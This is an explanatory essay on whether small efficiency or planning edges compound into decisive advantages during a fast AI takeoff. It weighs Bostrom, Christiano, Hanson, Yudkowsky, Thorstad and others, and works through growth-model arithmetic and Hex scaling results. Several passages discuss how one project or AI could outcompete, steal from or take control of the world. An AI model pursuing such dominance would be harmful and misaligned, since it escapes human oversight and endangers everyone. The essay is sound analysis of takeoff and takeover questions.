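# Whether small efficiency gains compound into decisive advantages during a fast AI takeoff

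## The question and the argument in four steps

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it or, in economic terms, in which its effect on growth accelerates sharply. Forecasters disagree about how long this would take and who would lead. Some think a developer, firm or country with slightly better planning or slightly more efficient methods could end up far ahead, because by then advances in AI would speed up further advances. Others expect returns to shrink, rivals to copy the better methods, and the wider economy to adopt new technology as slowly as usual.

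Suppose two AI developers have the same staff, money and computers, but one finds a way to get 5% more out of its machines. If both double their capability every year and nothing else changes, the first developer stays 5% ahead, a lead of about 26 days. If it instead puts the gain into research and makes all its later progress 5% faster, it will be about 41% ahead by the time the second developer has doubled its capability ten times, and eight times as capable after sixty doublings. Sixty doublings take sixty years at one a year, but only five years at one a month. If the second developer hires someone who knows the trick six weeks after its discovery, there is hardly any gap. The effect of the same 5% gain therefore depends on how it is used and how soon the rival has it too.

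### Terms

An efficiency gain means more output from the same inputs, or the same output from fewer, such as training the same model with less computing power. Researchers often include such gains in a measure called effective compute, which Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten explains as computing power adjusted for progress in software. The developer in the example has 5% more effective compute than the rival.

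A lead is the distance between first and second place, measured either in time (the follower is four months behind) or as a ratio of capability (the leader's systems do twice as much). A four-month lead is a ratio of about 1.26 when capability doubles every year and 16 when it doubles every month. A follower who stays the same number of months behind can therefore fall much further behind in capability during a takeoff.

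Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who have it to those who do not, whether by purchase, copying, hiring, leaks or theft.

The most demanding term is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of the idea led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant suggested the United States of 1945, then the only country with atomic bombs, as a possible case. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry. Grace replied that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have had a hard time doing the same. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that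 a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. A developer's lead therefore has to be large relative to what rivals have at the time, and rivals in a takeoff will have advanced AI of their own. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines a less extreme outcome, in which one economy pulls permanently away from another without conquering anyone.

### Fast, slow and sudden

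Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In more recent usage, a fast takeoff tends to mean months or less, with little warning in the wider economy, and a slow one means years.

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines a slow takeoff in terms that can be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff involves growth about six times the current rate of roughly 3%.

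Very few known cases in history would fail this test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reviews estimates of world output that reach far back into prehistory and lists two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no sign that it had previously doubled in 24,000 years or less. The records for that period are sparse, and two prehistoric cases are weak evidence either way.

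The test could also classify steady AI progress as a fast takeoff, because AI might improve for years while adding little to world output until shortly before it transforms everything. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises this objection, and the comments on the post include a useful calculation in reply. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, since the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1% as much as people, so the total was about 1. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the total doubles over those four years, before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow.

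If the tripling is instead a tenfold increase, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, and the economy has grown by about an eighth in the four years before it. This takeoff fails the test even though it involves no sudden jump. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* rejects world output as the main yardstick for reasons like this. That may go too far, but the test measures AI's effect on the economy, and a developer's lead can grow a good deal before it shows up in economic output.

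A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Astral Codex Ten compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. The comparison comes from a discussion of a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson expected no sudden leap, but he expected only about three years between AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems within another year.

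Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a fast takeoff since the 2000s, makes a related point from the other side of the debate in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). An almost critical pile preceded the first critical nuclear reactor, but only by about an hour. Someone looking back can nearly always find a predecessor, but it may have given no useful warning. Small gains don't need a breakthrough to compound, and a smooth process can carry two developers very far apart if it runs through enough doublings.

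### Two kinds of friction

Deployment friction is anything that slows the holder of a better method in using it widely, such as regulatory approval, staff retraining or scarce hardware. Imitation friction is anything that slows rivals in copying the method, such as secrecy, export controls or missing skills. The two have opposite effects on a lead, which is easy to miss when both are treated as reasons to expect gradual change. Deployment friction holds the leader back and gives everyone else time to catch up, while imitation friction protects the leader.

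Vaccines are an example. Yudkowsky argued in the exchange with Christiano that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is bureaucratic. A company whose AI cuts design time to an hour is more efficient but gains almost nothing in the market. If rivals need five years to work out the method, the company will still have its edge when the regulator speeds up or the method finds another use. If they need six months, they will catch up before the method produces any extra sales.

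When both frictions are low, the whole industry improves quickly and nobody gets far ahead. A lead grows most easily when its holder can use a method immediately and others cannot get it, which is most likely to happen inside an AI developer's own research department. A laboratory that uses its best model to build the next one does not need a drug regulator's approval or customers who are willing to retrain. Even severe friction in the outside economy may therefore do little to slow this internal use, though a shortage of chips would slow it.

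Chips belong on both lists, because a shortage limits how widely the leader can run a new system and how quickly a follower can match it. A follower may copy the method and still remain behind. According to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows that efficiency gains that close a gap in capability do not necessarily close the gap in deployment, and certainly do not close the gap in infrastructure.

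### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for small gains becoming decisive comes down to four premises.

1. A modest gain in planning or efficiency gives its holder a real advantage. This fails if something else is holding the developer back, such as a shortage of data, so that a better method leaves results about where they were.
2. The advantage raises the holder's capacity to make further gains. This fails if each improvement makes the next one harder to find by more than it helps in finding it.
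3. Rivals do not obtain the gain in time. This fails if they can buy, copy, steal or rediscover the method before the leader has built much on top of it.
4. The resulting gap becomes decisive. This fails if rivals who are well behind still have enough weapons, money or allies to hold their own.

All four premises have to hold, which makes the argument easier to break than it may look. But they are not independent. If improvements feed back very strongly, rivals have less time to copy them and the eventual gap is bigger, so strong evidence for the second premise is also some evidence for the two after it. Fast copying, however, can deprive any single developer of the benefit even if improvements still compound across the industry.

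The last step is also larger than people tend to assume. KatjaGrace's reading group discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget trying to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano said that a 1,000-fold increase in productivity would still leave such a team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a 10,000-fold increase would give it a modest fraction of world output. A richer team would need a smaller increase. Other participants objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal from it or disable the right part of it. Christiano did not rule out a decisive advantage, but thought it depended on a rapid jump that took most of the world by surprise.

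*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a survey of expert opinion, describes a compact version of the whole argument, the "dominance doctrine." Its adherents expect AI systems to take over most AI research. They think any gap between the leader and the rest could only grow from then on, so whoever crossed that threshold first with even a small lead could make it insurmountable, first in AI and then in military technology. The doctrine includes little explanation of where the small lead comes from. It also assumes that followers cannot get hold of the leader's methods once research is automated, a claim about imitation friction that needs its own evidence.

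### Where the argument came from

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that machine improvement feeds on itself. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the passage, which doesn't mention competitors. Good was asking how far machines would improve, and the question of who would own the best one came later.

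The question came up in earnest in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks on a shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool sells almost nothing, keeps its improvements to itself, and goes on improving until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

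The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart's team, which tried in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the project failed because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. We can't conclude from one failed project that no such project could succeed. Yudkowsky also thought the feedback in Engelbart's case was too weak to count, because the tools never improved the minds using them, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own design would improve its own mind.

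By the end, Hanson and Yudkowsky had largely narrowed their disagreement to "locality", meaning whether one project could race ahead of the others. Hanson could imagine the whole AI sector growing very fast, but expected leaked information and shared standards to prevent any one project from pulling ahead. He argued that even twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he thought was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter far more than accumulated content. He added that his case did not depend on extreme speed, because a takeoff lasting two years would be enough. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of.

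In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about returns, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its improvements to improve itself. Bostrom's 2014 book supplied the vocabulary of takeoff speeds and decisive advantage.

Christiano's 2018 post gave the gradual view its best-known form. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already change the world almost as much. A powerful system would then arrive in an economy that weaker AI had already transformed. Yudkowsky's 2021 reply disputed that nearly the same technology would have nearly the same effect, and asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. The example shows that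 small differences in method can go with enormous differences in outcome, although online retail rewards size and early entry in ways that AI research may not. Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would get past regulators in time to double the economy, which raises the question of what a slow takeoff has to assume about such delays. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

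## When a small gain grows and when it stays small

The second premise, that an advantage increases its holder's ability to make further gains, can be tested most directly with arithmetic. Suppose a leader has a 5% edge over a follower and, for now, that neither can copy the other. The rule by which capability grows then determines what happens to the edge.

### A 5% edge under three growth rules

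If a leader and a follower both grow exponentially at the same rate, a one-time 5% gain leaves the ratio between them at 1.05, as with the two developers who double their capability every year, but the gap in units widens. For example, at a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.50 a year, or about 65% annually, a leader who starts at 105 and a follower who starts at 100 are about 740 units apart after ten years.

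If both start level but the leader grows slightly faster, at 0.525 a year against 0.50, the ratio between them is 1.28 after ten years and reaches 100 after about 184 years. If both rates were ten times higher, at 5.25 and 5.0, the ratio would reach 100 in about 18 years.

In both cases, including the one that takes eighteen years, the follower has to grow by a factor of 10^40 before the leader is 100 times ahead. The leader's growth factor is the follower's raised to the power 1.05, so the ratio between them is the follower's growth factor raised to the power 0.05. Even a twofold lead requires the follower to grow about a millionfold. It is hard to think of a technology that could improve by a factor of 10^40, however fast the takeoff. A slightly higher growth rate can produce a useful lead, but probably not an overwhelming one.

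Talk of an "explosion" usually has a different rule behind it, in which the growth rate itself rises with size. A developer whose capability has doubled also grows twice as fast in percentage terms. As an equation this is dY/dt = kY², where Y is capability and k is a constant, and the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting capability. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The denominator shrinks to zero at the time T = 1/(kY₀), and the curve goes to infinity there.

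If the follower's capability would become infinite at time T, a leader that starts with 5% more capability gets there at about 0.95T. Halfway to T, the leader is still only about 10% ahead. It has about 1.9 times the follower's capability at 0.90T and 21 times at 0.95T. If T is ten years, that last increase happens in the six months after year nine.

However, the leader always stays ahead by the same amount of time. Both developers follow the same curve, and the leader reaches each point on it about 0.048T earlier, or a little under six months if T is ten years.

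### Why the infinity belongs to the model

The equation produces an infinity because it assumes that every increase in capability raises the growth rate, however high capability already is, and because it leaves out chips, electricity and the time an experiment takes. Since nothing in the world becomes infinite, some limit missing from the equation must constrain growth before T.

Thorstad (2024) gives a good example from demography in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960, it became infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 was a little over eight billion. The United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

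A ceiling on capability also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. If capability follows the hyperbolic curve up to a ceiling of M times the follower's starting level and then stops, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's peaks at 1 + M/21. That peak is just under 2 for a ceiling of 20 times the starting level, 5.8 for 100 times, and about 49 for 1,000 times. The follower reaches the same ceiling 0.048T after the leader, and the ratio falls back to 1. Hyperbolic growth therefore turns a small edge into a big one only if there is a lot of room for improvement, and the edge lasts only if the leader uses it before the follower catches up.

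The argument doesn't depend on intelligence actually becoming infinite. In Bostrom's version of the model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. The thousandfold increase would be enough for Bostrom's purposes.

### Returns to reinvestment

The growth rule depends on returns to reinvestment, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. One way to write this is dY/dt = kY^p, where Y is a developer's capability and a higher p means higher returns. If p is 1, the percentage growth rate stays the same as capability rises, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with capability, and p = 2 is the hyperbolic case above.

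If p is below 1, each improvement still helps with the next one, but too little to sustain the percentage growth rate, so a head start fades. With p at one half, a 5% head start shrinks to 0.5% by the time the follower has grown a hundredfold. With the same p, a research method that is permanently 5% better produces a lead that slowly rises and levels off at about 10%.

The table compares the rules at the same amount of progress by the follower, so calendar speed doesn't affect the comparison. Each figure is the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

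| Growth rule and edge | Follower has grown 10-fold | Follower has grown 20-fold |
|---|---|---|
| p = ½, 5% larger start | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Exponential, 5% larger start | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Exponential, 5% higher growth rate | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2), 5% larger start | 1.9 | 21 |

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, examines the same question using the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to less than one. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

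The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the pile had reached 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on the delay in each round as well as on the return. The delay is long for a developer who must wait for a new chip factory between rounds of improvement, and short for one who can rewrite software and run it the same day. Yudkowsky intended the pile as a simple first case, not as evidence about AI, and pointed out that Fermi understood uranium far better than anyone understands the design of minds.

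Yudkowsky describes low, middling and high returns. Low returns would produce an "intelligence fizzle". An AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w, and adding that gain to the next round's work hardly helps. If w is 1,000, the first round returns 6.908 units, the second returns 6.915, and the third is the same as the second to three decimal places. With returns this low, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy, and might not be worth building.

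Middling returns lead to an "intelligence combustion", in which AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and overall growth speeds up smoothly. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the total, so none pulls far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy could eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

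High returns produce an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky's main evidence for them is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If better minds became drastically harder to find at each step, we would expect evolution to have slowed. Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, while an AI could do something similar.

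Yudkowsky calls this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it has gaps. It is some evidence that improving intelligence did not get steeply harder for evolution's blind search on the way to human level. It is much weaker evidence about the difficulty beyond that level, or about the difficulty for engineers, who look for improvements in other ways. Evolution also did not use the brains it produced to design the next ones, so its record does not directly measure returns to reinvestment.

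In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky also claimed that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", because gradual progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Kaj Sotala's summary of the argument, printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky, includes two programs that stopped improving. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to make them run faster, can speed itself up once and then has nothing left to improve. EURISKO, which could revise its own rules of thumb and its rules for revising them, eventually ran out of useful changes.

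The claim is too strong. Steady exponential growth does need p to be exactly 1, but with p at one half, growth continues indefinitely at a falling percentage rate and would look gradual. The world economy has also grown roughly exponentially for a long time. In *Intro to Innovation*, Hanson suggests that two forces have roughly cancelled out: early innovations make later ones easier to pursue, but people tend to pursue the easiest and most valuable ones first. He expects the second force to eventually outweigh the first, because growth rates commonly rise and then fall.

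### The case for weak returns

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to build a simple model of weak returns in a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially over more than thirty years, yet chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence will grow at a rate proportional to its logarithm. Intelligence at time T is then roughly T log T, which grows barely faster than linearly.

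Under this rule, a machine with a million units of intelligence gains only twice as many units per year as a machine with a thousand. If the leader has 1,050 units when the follower has 1,000, it will be about 100 units ahead when the follower reaches a million. Its lead will have doubled in units but shrunk from 5% to 0.01%.

Felten thought diminishing returns of this kind were very plausible for machine design, but said nobody can know for sure. The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 100 points of rating advantage multiplies a player's odds by about 1.8, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. More importantly, a stronger chess program doesn't help its programmers write the next one, so the rating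 curve contains no feedback to measure.

Felten also moved too quickly from ruling out infinite growth to ruling out any growth faster than exponential. Population growth accelerated for a long time without becoming infinite, and a developer's small edge would need only a period of such growth to widen.

Thorstad notes that most descriptions of an intelligence explosion require machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so showing that growth is fast now isn't enough. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. To Thorstad, the claim that growth would stay faster than this is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Thorstad then looks for reasons to expect a slowdown.

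One reason is that ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

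The chip figures can also support the other side. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or 21 to 22 times over the period, so each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. If a technology did research itself, and each doubling added more than 14% to the research effort, its growth would accelerate even if ideas were getting harder to find at the same rate as in semiconductors. Bostrom's formula, which Thorstad discusses at length, has the same structure. It divides "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort going into improvement, by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving further. Growth in intelligence speeds up whenever the effort rises faster than the difficulty.

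Thorstad answers that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problems, and that no researcher, human or artificial, can avoid this. That is probably right, but it only addresses how hard new discoveries become. Researchers still have to measure, in AI research itself, whether AI adds enough effort to outpace the growing difficulty, and for how long.

Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process will run at most ten times faster. If a bottleneck similarly capped capability at ten times its starting level, a leader with hyperbolic growth and a 5% head start would never get more than about 1.5 times ahead. Yudkowsky answers that AI systems would look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out. This seems persuasive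 when the bottleneck is a slow algorithm, since someone may find a different one, but less so for mines, power stations and chip plants, which Thorstad thinks nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Thorstad also criticises an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that is close to the claim about small edges. Chalmers held that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to an increase of well over 10% in the next generation of machines. His example was Alan Turing, who he thought was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design anything similar.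 Both objections seem right, because we cannot infer from one early success what returns will be after many rounds of improvement.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson questions how improvement happens and who gets it. In a June 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", he imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including the theory itself, and soon improves the whole world. Nobody expects this to happen, because making tea better and making cars better have little in common. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similarly broad word for being good at many separate mental tasks, and that no single discovery will improve them all.

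*The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about a future economy of emulated brains, applies this to the idea of one project taking over. The passage, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, describes a scenario in which a small team finds a powerful new design for its AI, which then finds related designs. Within days to months, the AI is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together. Hanson compares this to the plot of a super-villain comic and lists fifteen objections, including that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

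A team is more likely to get far ahead by luck when progress depends on a few big discoveries than when it depends on many small ones. Suppose the quality of a system depends on four big discoveries, and each team has an even chance of making each one. The average team makes two, but teams with one or three are common, so luck alone often puts a team 50% above or below the average. If quality depends on 10,000 small discoveries instead, the average team makes 5,000, and the typical deviation is about 50, or 1%.

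AI progress since 2011 gives Hanson some support on this point. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. But the transformer, the design both models use, was one fairly simple idea that made a large difference.

Hanson also doubts that a small edge helps much in competition. In a 2011 live debate included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky suggested that a company whose emulated workers run 10% faster than anyone else's might capture the whole market. Hanson replied that products compete on many dimensions, and that even being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, but "only because the market is inefficient". He recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took ten years to go out of business.

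### When the improvement acts on the improver

The main reply to Hanson is that an AI, unlike a better car, can work on itself. Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. For a human programmer, this would be just another finished task. But if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can switch to the new one and use its better memory in every later task, including the next round of improvements.

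Sotala expresses the change as a move from y = f(t), where progress depends on the passage of time, to dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. Someone who spends the interest on a bond gains the same amount each year, while someone who reinvests it gains exponentially. Sotala's reply establishes that feedback exists, but not how strong it is or how fast growth will be. If f(y) is proportional to y, growth is exponential, and if it is proportional to y², growth is hyperbolic. If f(y) is the logarithm of y, the result is the slow growth Felten describes, even though Felten's machines also improve themselves.

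A general advantage in finding improvements weakens the argument from many small innovations. Luck evens out over 10,000 discoveries only if a team's chances of making one have little to do with its chances of making another. A team whose AI is 5% better at finding improvements of every kind will make about 5,250 discoveries instead of 5,000, and the extra 250 is five times the typical deviation. Small innovations would then add up in that team's favour without the need for any single breakthrough.

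This requires research ability to be general enough for one improvement to help almost everywhere, and the comparison with betterness implies that it isn't. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, defends the idea of general intelligence by comparing it to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother in the sense that he would beat her at free weights, on a weight machine and at many other tasks, and people who are good at one of these tend to be good at the others. The essay argues that mental abilities are related in a similar way. Hanson accepts that they are in people, but thinks the reason may be something like overall brain chemistry, or the fact that most tasks use many of the same parts of the brain. Neither explanation points to a master design that one team could discover. However, a developer with a 5% edge doesn't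 need a master design, only an AI that is somewhat better at most kinds of AI research.

Hanson's stronger point is that the effect of feedback depends on who benefits from it. In the 2011 debate, he said that if emulated workers ran twenty times faster than people but no team could run them more cheaply than another, the whole economy would grow faster and no group would gain a local advantage. Yudkowsky raised the same issue in his closing remarks, saying that if each project does only a small fraction of the world's thinking about AI, no single project's improvement becomes self-sustaining.

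The hyperbolic equation can represent both positions. In the version above, each developer's growth rate depends on its own capability, and a 5% head start becomes a 21-fold lead. If the growth rate instead depends on the combined capability of all developers, because each builds on what the others discover, they all grow at the same percentage rate at any given moment. The leader then stays exactly 5% ahead, even though total capability still grows hyperbolically.

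## How much a modest edge in planning is worth

The argument's first premise is that a modest gain in planning or efficiency gives a real advantage, the size of which depends on the contest. A slightly better planner may be hard to tell apart from a rival on a single decision, but is very likely to finish ahead over a thousand, provided that no single mistake is fatal.

### One round and a thousand

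Suppose two firms compete in a series of rounds with equal stakes, and better planning gives one of them a 52% chance of winning each round. If the rounds are independent, that firm will win a majority of 101 rounds about 66% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 rounds about 90% of the time.

| Chance of winning each round | Chance of winning most of 101 | Chance of winning most of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
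| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 52% | 66% | 90% |
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |

This happens because skill adds up faster than luck. Over 101 rounds, the firm with the 52% chance wins four more rounds than its rival on average, but luck typically shifts the margin by about ten in either direction. Over 1,001 rounds, the average margin is 40 and the typical shift is only about 32. A firm with half the edge needs about four times as many rounds to be equally likely to finish ahead.

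However, the average score after 1,001 rounds is only about 521 to 480. If each round decides one customer, the better planner gets 52% of the market. But if whoever wins the most rounds takes everything, as can happen when an industry settles on one technical standard, that planner gets the whole market nine times out of ten.

The gains can also compound, but with a slight edge they do so only if the bets are small. Suppose the better firm stakes a fixed share of its wealth on each round and either wins or loses that amount. Its wealth grows fastest if the firm stakes 4%, and after 1,001 rounds it will typically have a little more than doubled. If the firm stakes 10%, it will typically have lost nearly two-thirds of its wealth, even though it still wins more rounds than it loses.

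The 90% figure also depends on the rounds being independent, and business decisions often aren't. If a company bases 91 product decisions on one demand forecast, most of them will probably succeed or fail together. If each of 11 forecasts determines the outcome of 91 rounds, the 1,001 rounds are equivalent to 11 independent ones, and the better planner has about a 55% chance of winning most of them.

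If the weaker firm copies the better method after the first 100 rounds, making the remaining 901 even, the better firm's chance of winning most of the 1,001 rounds again falls to about 55%. The better firm also has to stay in business long enough for its luck to average out. If every round carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankruptcy, it has about a 37% chance of surviving all 1,001.

### What extra computing power wins in games

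Board games come close to this ideal contest, and performance in Hex is especially easy to measure. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself. Jones saved copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair.

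Training with ten times as much computing power raised a player's rating by about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed that a much simpler game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time.

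Jones thought the correspondence might be a coincidence. If the same rule holds for small differences, a player with 5% more computing power will win about 51% of games, and will win the majority of games in a 1,001-game match about 78% of the time. A player would need about 8% more computing power to have a 52% chance of winning each game.

An edge in Hex is useful only within a certain range. A network with too little training still plays at random even with extra computing power, and a network that already plays perfectly can't improve. Jones's best networks reached perfect play even on the 9×9 board. But the computing power needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size, so an edge stays useful for longer on harder problems. Between the two extremes, performance improved smoothly, without the sudden jumps that discovering a key insight might have caused.

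A less well-trained player can also make up some of the difference by searching further ahead during the game. In Jones's tests, ten times as much training had about the same effect as fifteen times as much search. A follower with a weaker system could therefore match a stronger one for a while, but it would have to run the extra search on every move.

The pattern in Hex seems to hold in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports a similar relationship between computing power and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

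But all of these games favour planning in ways that business and politics do not. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and practice takes little time or computing power. Jones's program learned perfect play on the 9×9 board in under three hours on a single graphics card. A program can also try a move, see what follows, and go back to the same position to try another. A company can't launch the same product twice in the same market to find out whether a lower price would have worked better.

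### The case against deep plans

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superior planning is worth much less in the real world than in chess. They were responding to the fear that an AI with long-term goals could take control from humanity, but most of their argument also applies to a developer that hopes to plan better than its rivals.

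They first separate short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge, writing a piece of software and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits fairly soon. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until the company has carried it out.

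The next premise is that the world becomes unpredictable beyond some horizon. Detailed computer models forecast the next few days' weather much better than simple averages do, but their advantage shrinks as they forecast further ahead. Eventually even the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple average. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of economies and other systems in which many people respond to one another.

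In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a large gain in precision may extend a forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. A 5% gain in precision extends it by about three and a half hours, and a thousandfold gain extends it by about twenty days.

Barak and Edelman concluded from this that more skill has diminishing returns in long-range strategy. Skill should be most valuable for problems that are difficult enough to reward it but short enough to be predictable. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery, but to have a much smaller advantage in running a company or a country.

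They add that AI systems are harder to train for long-term goals. A system that gets feedback only at the end of a plan will learn little if nearly every attempt fails along the way. If each step carries a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a plan with 100 steps has a 37% chance of surviving, but a plan with 1,000 steps has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

Barak and Edelman's last premise is that an AI that makes long-term plans would be competing with people who have short-term AI of their own, including AI engineers, advisers and security tools, rather than with people as they are today. To dominate, it would have to be much better than that combination, and they doubt that it would be. They present this conclusion as more likely than not, and accept that an AI capable of long-term planning may be possible.

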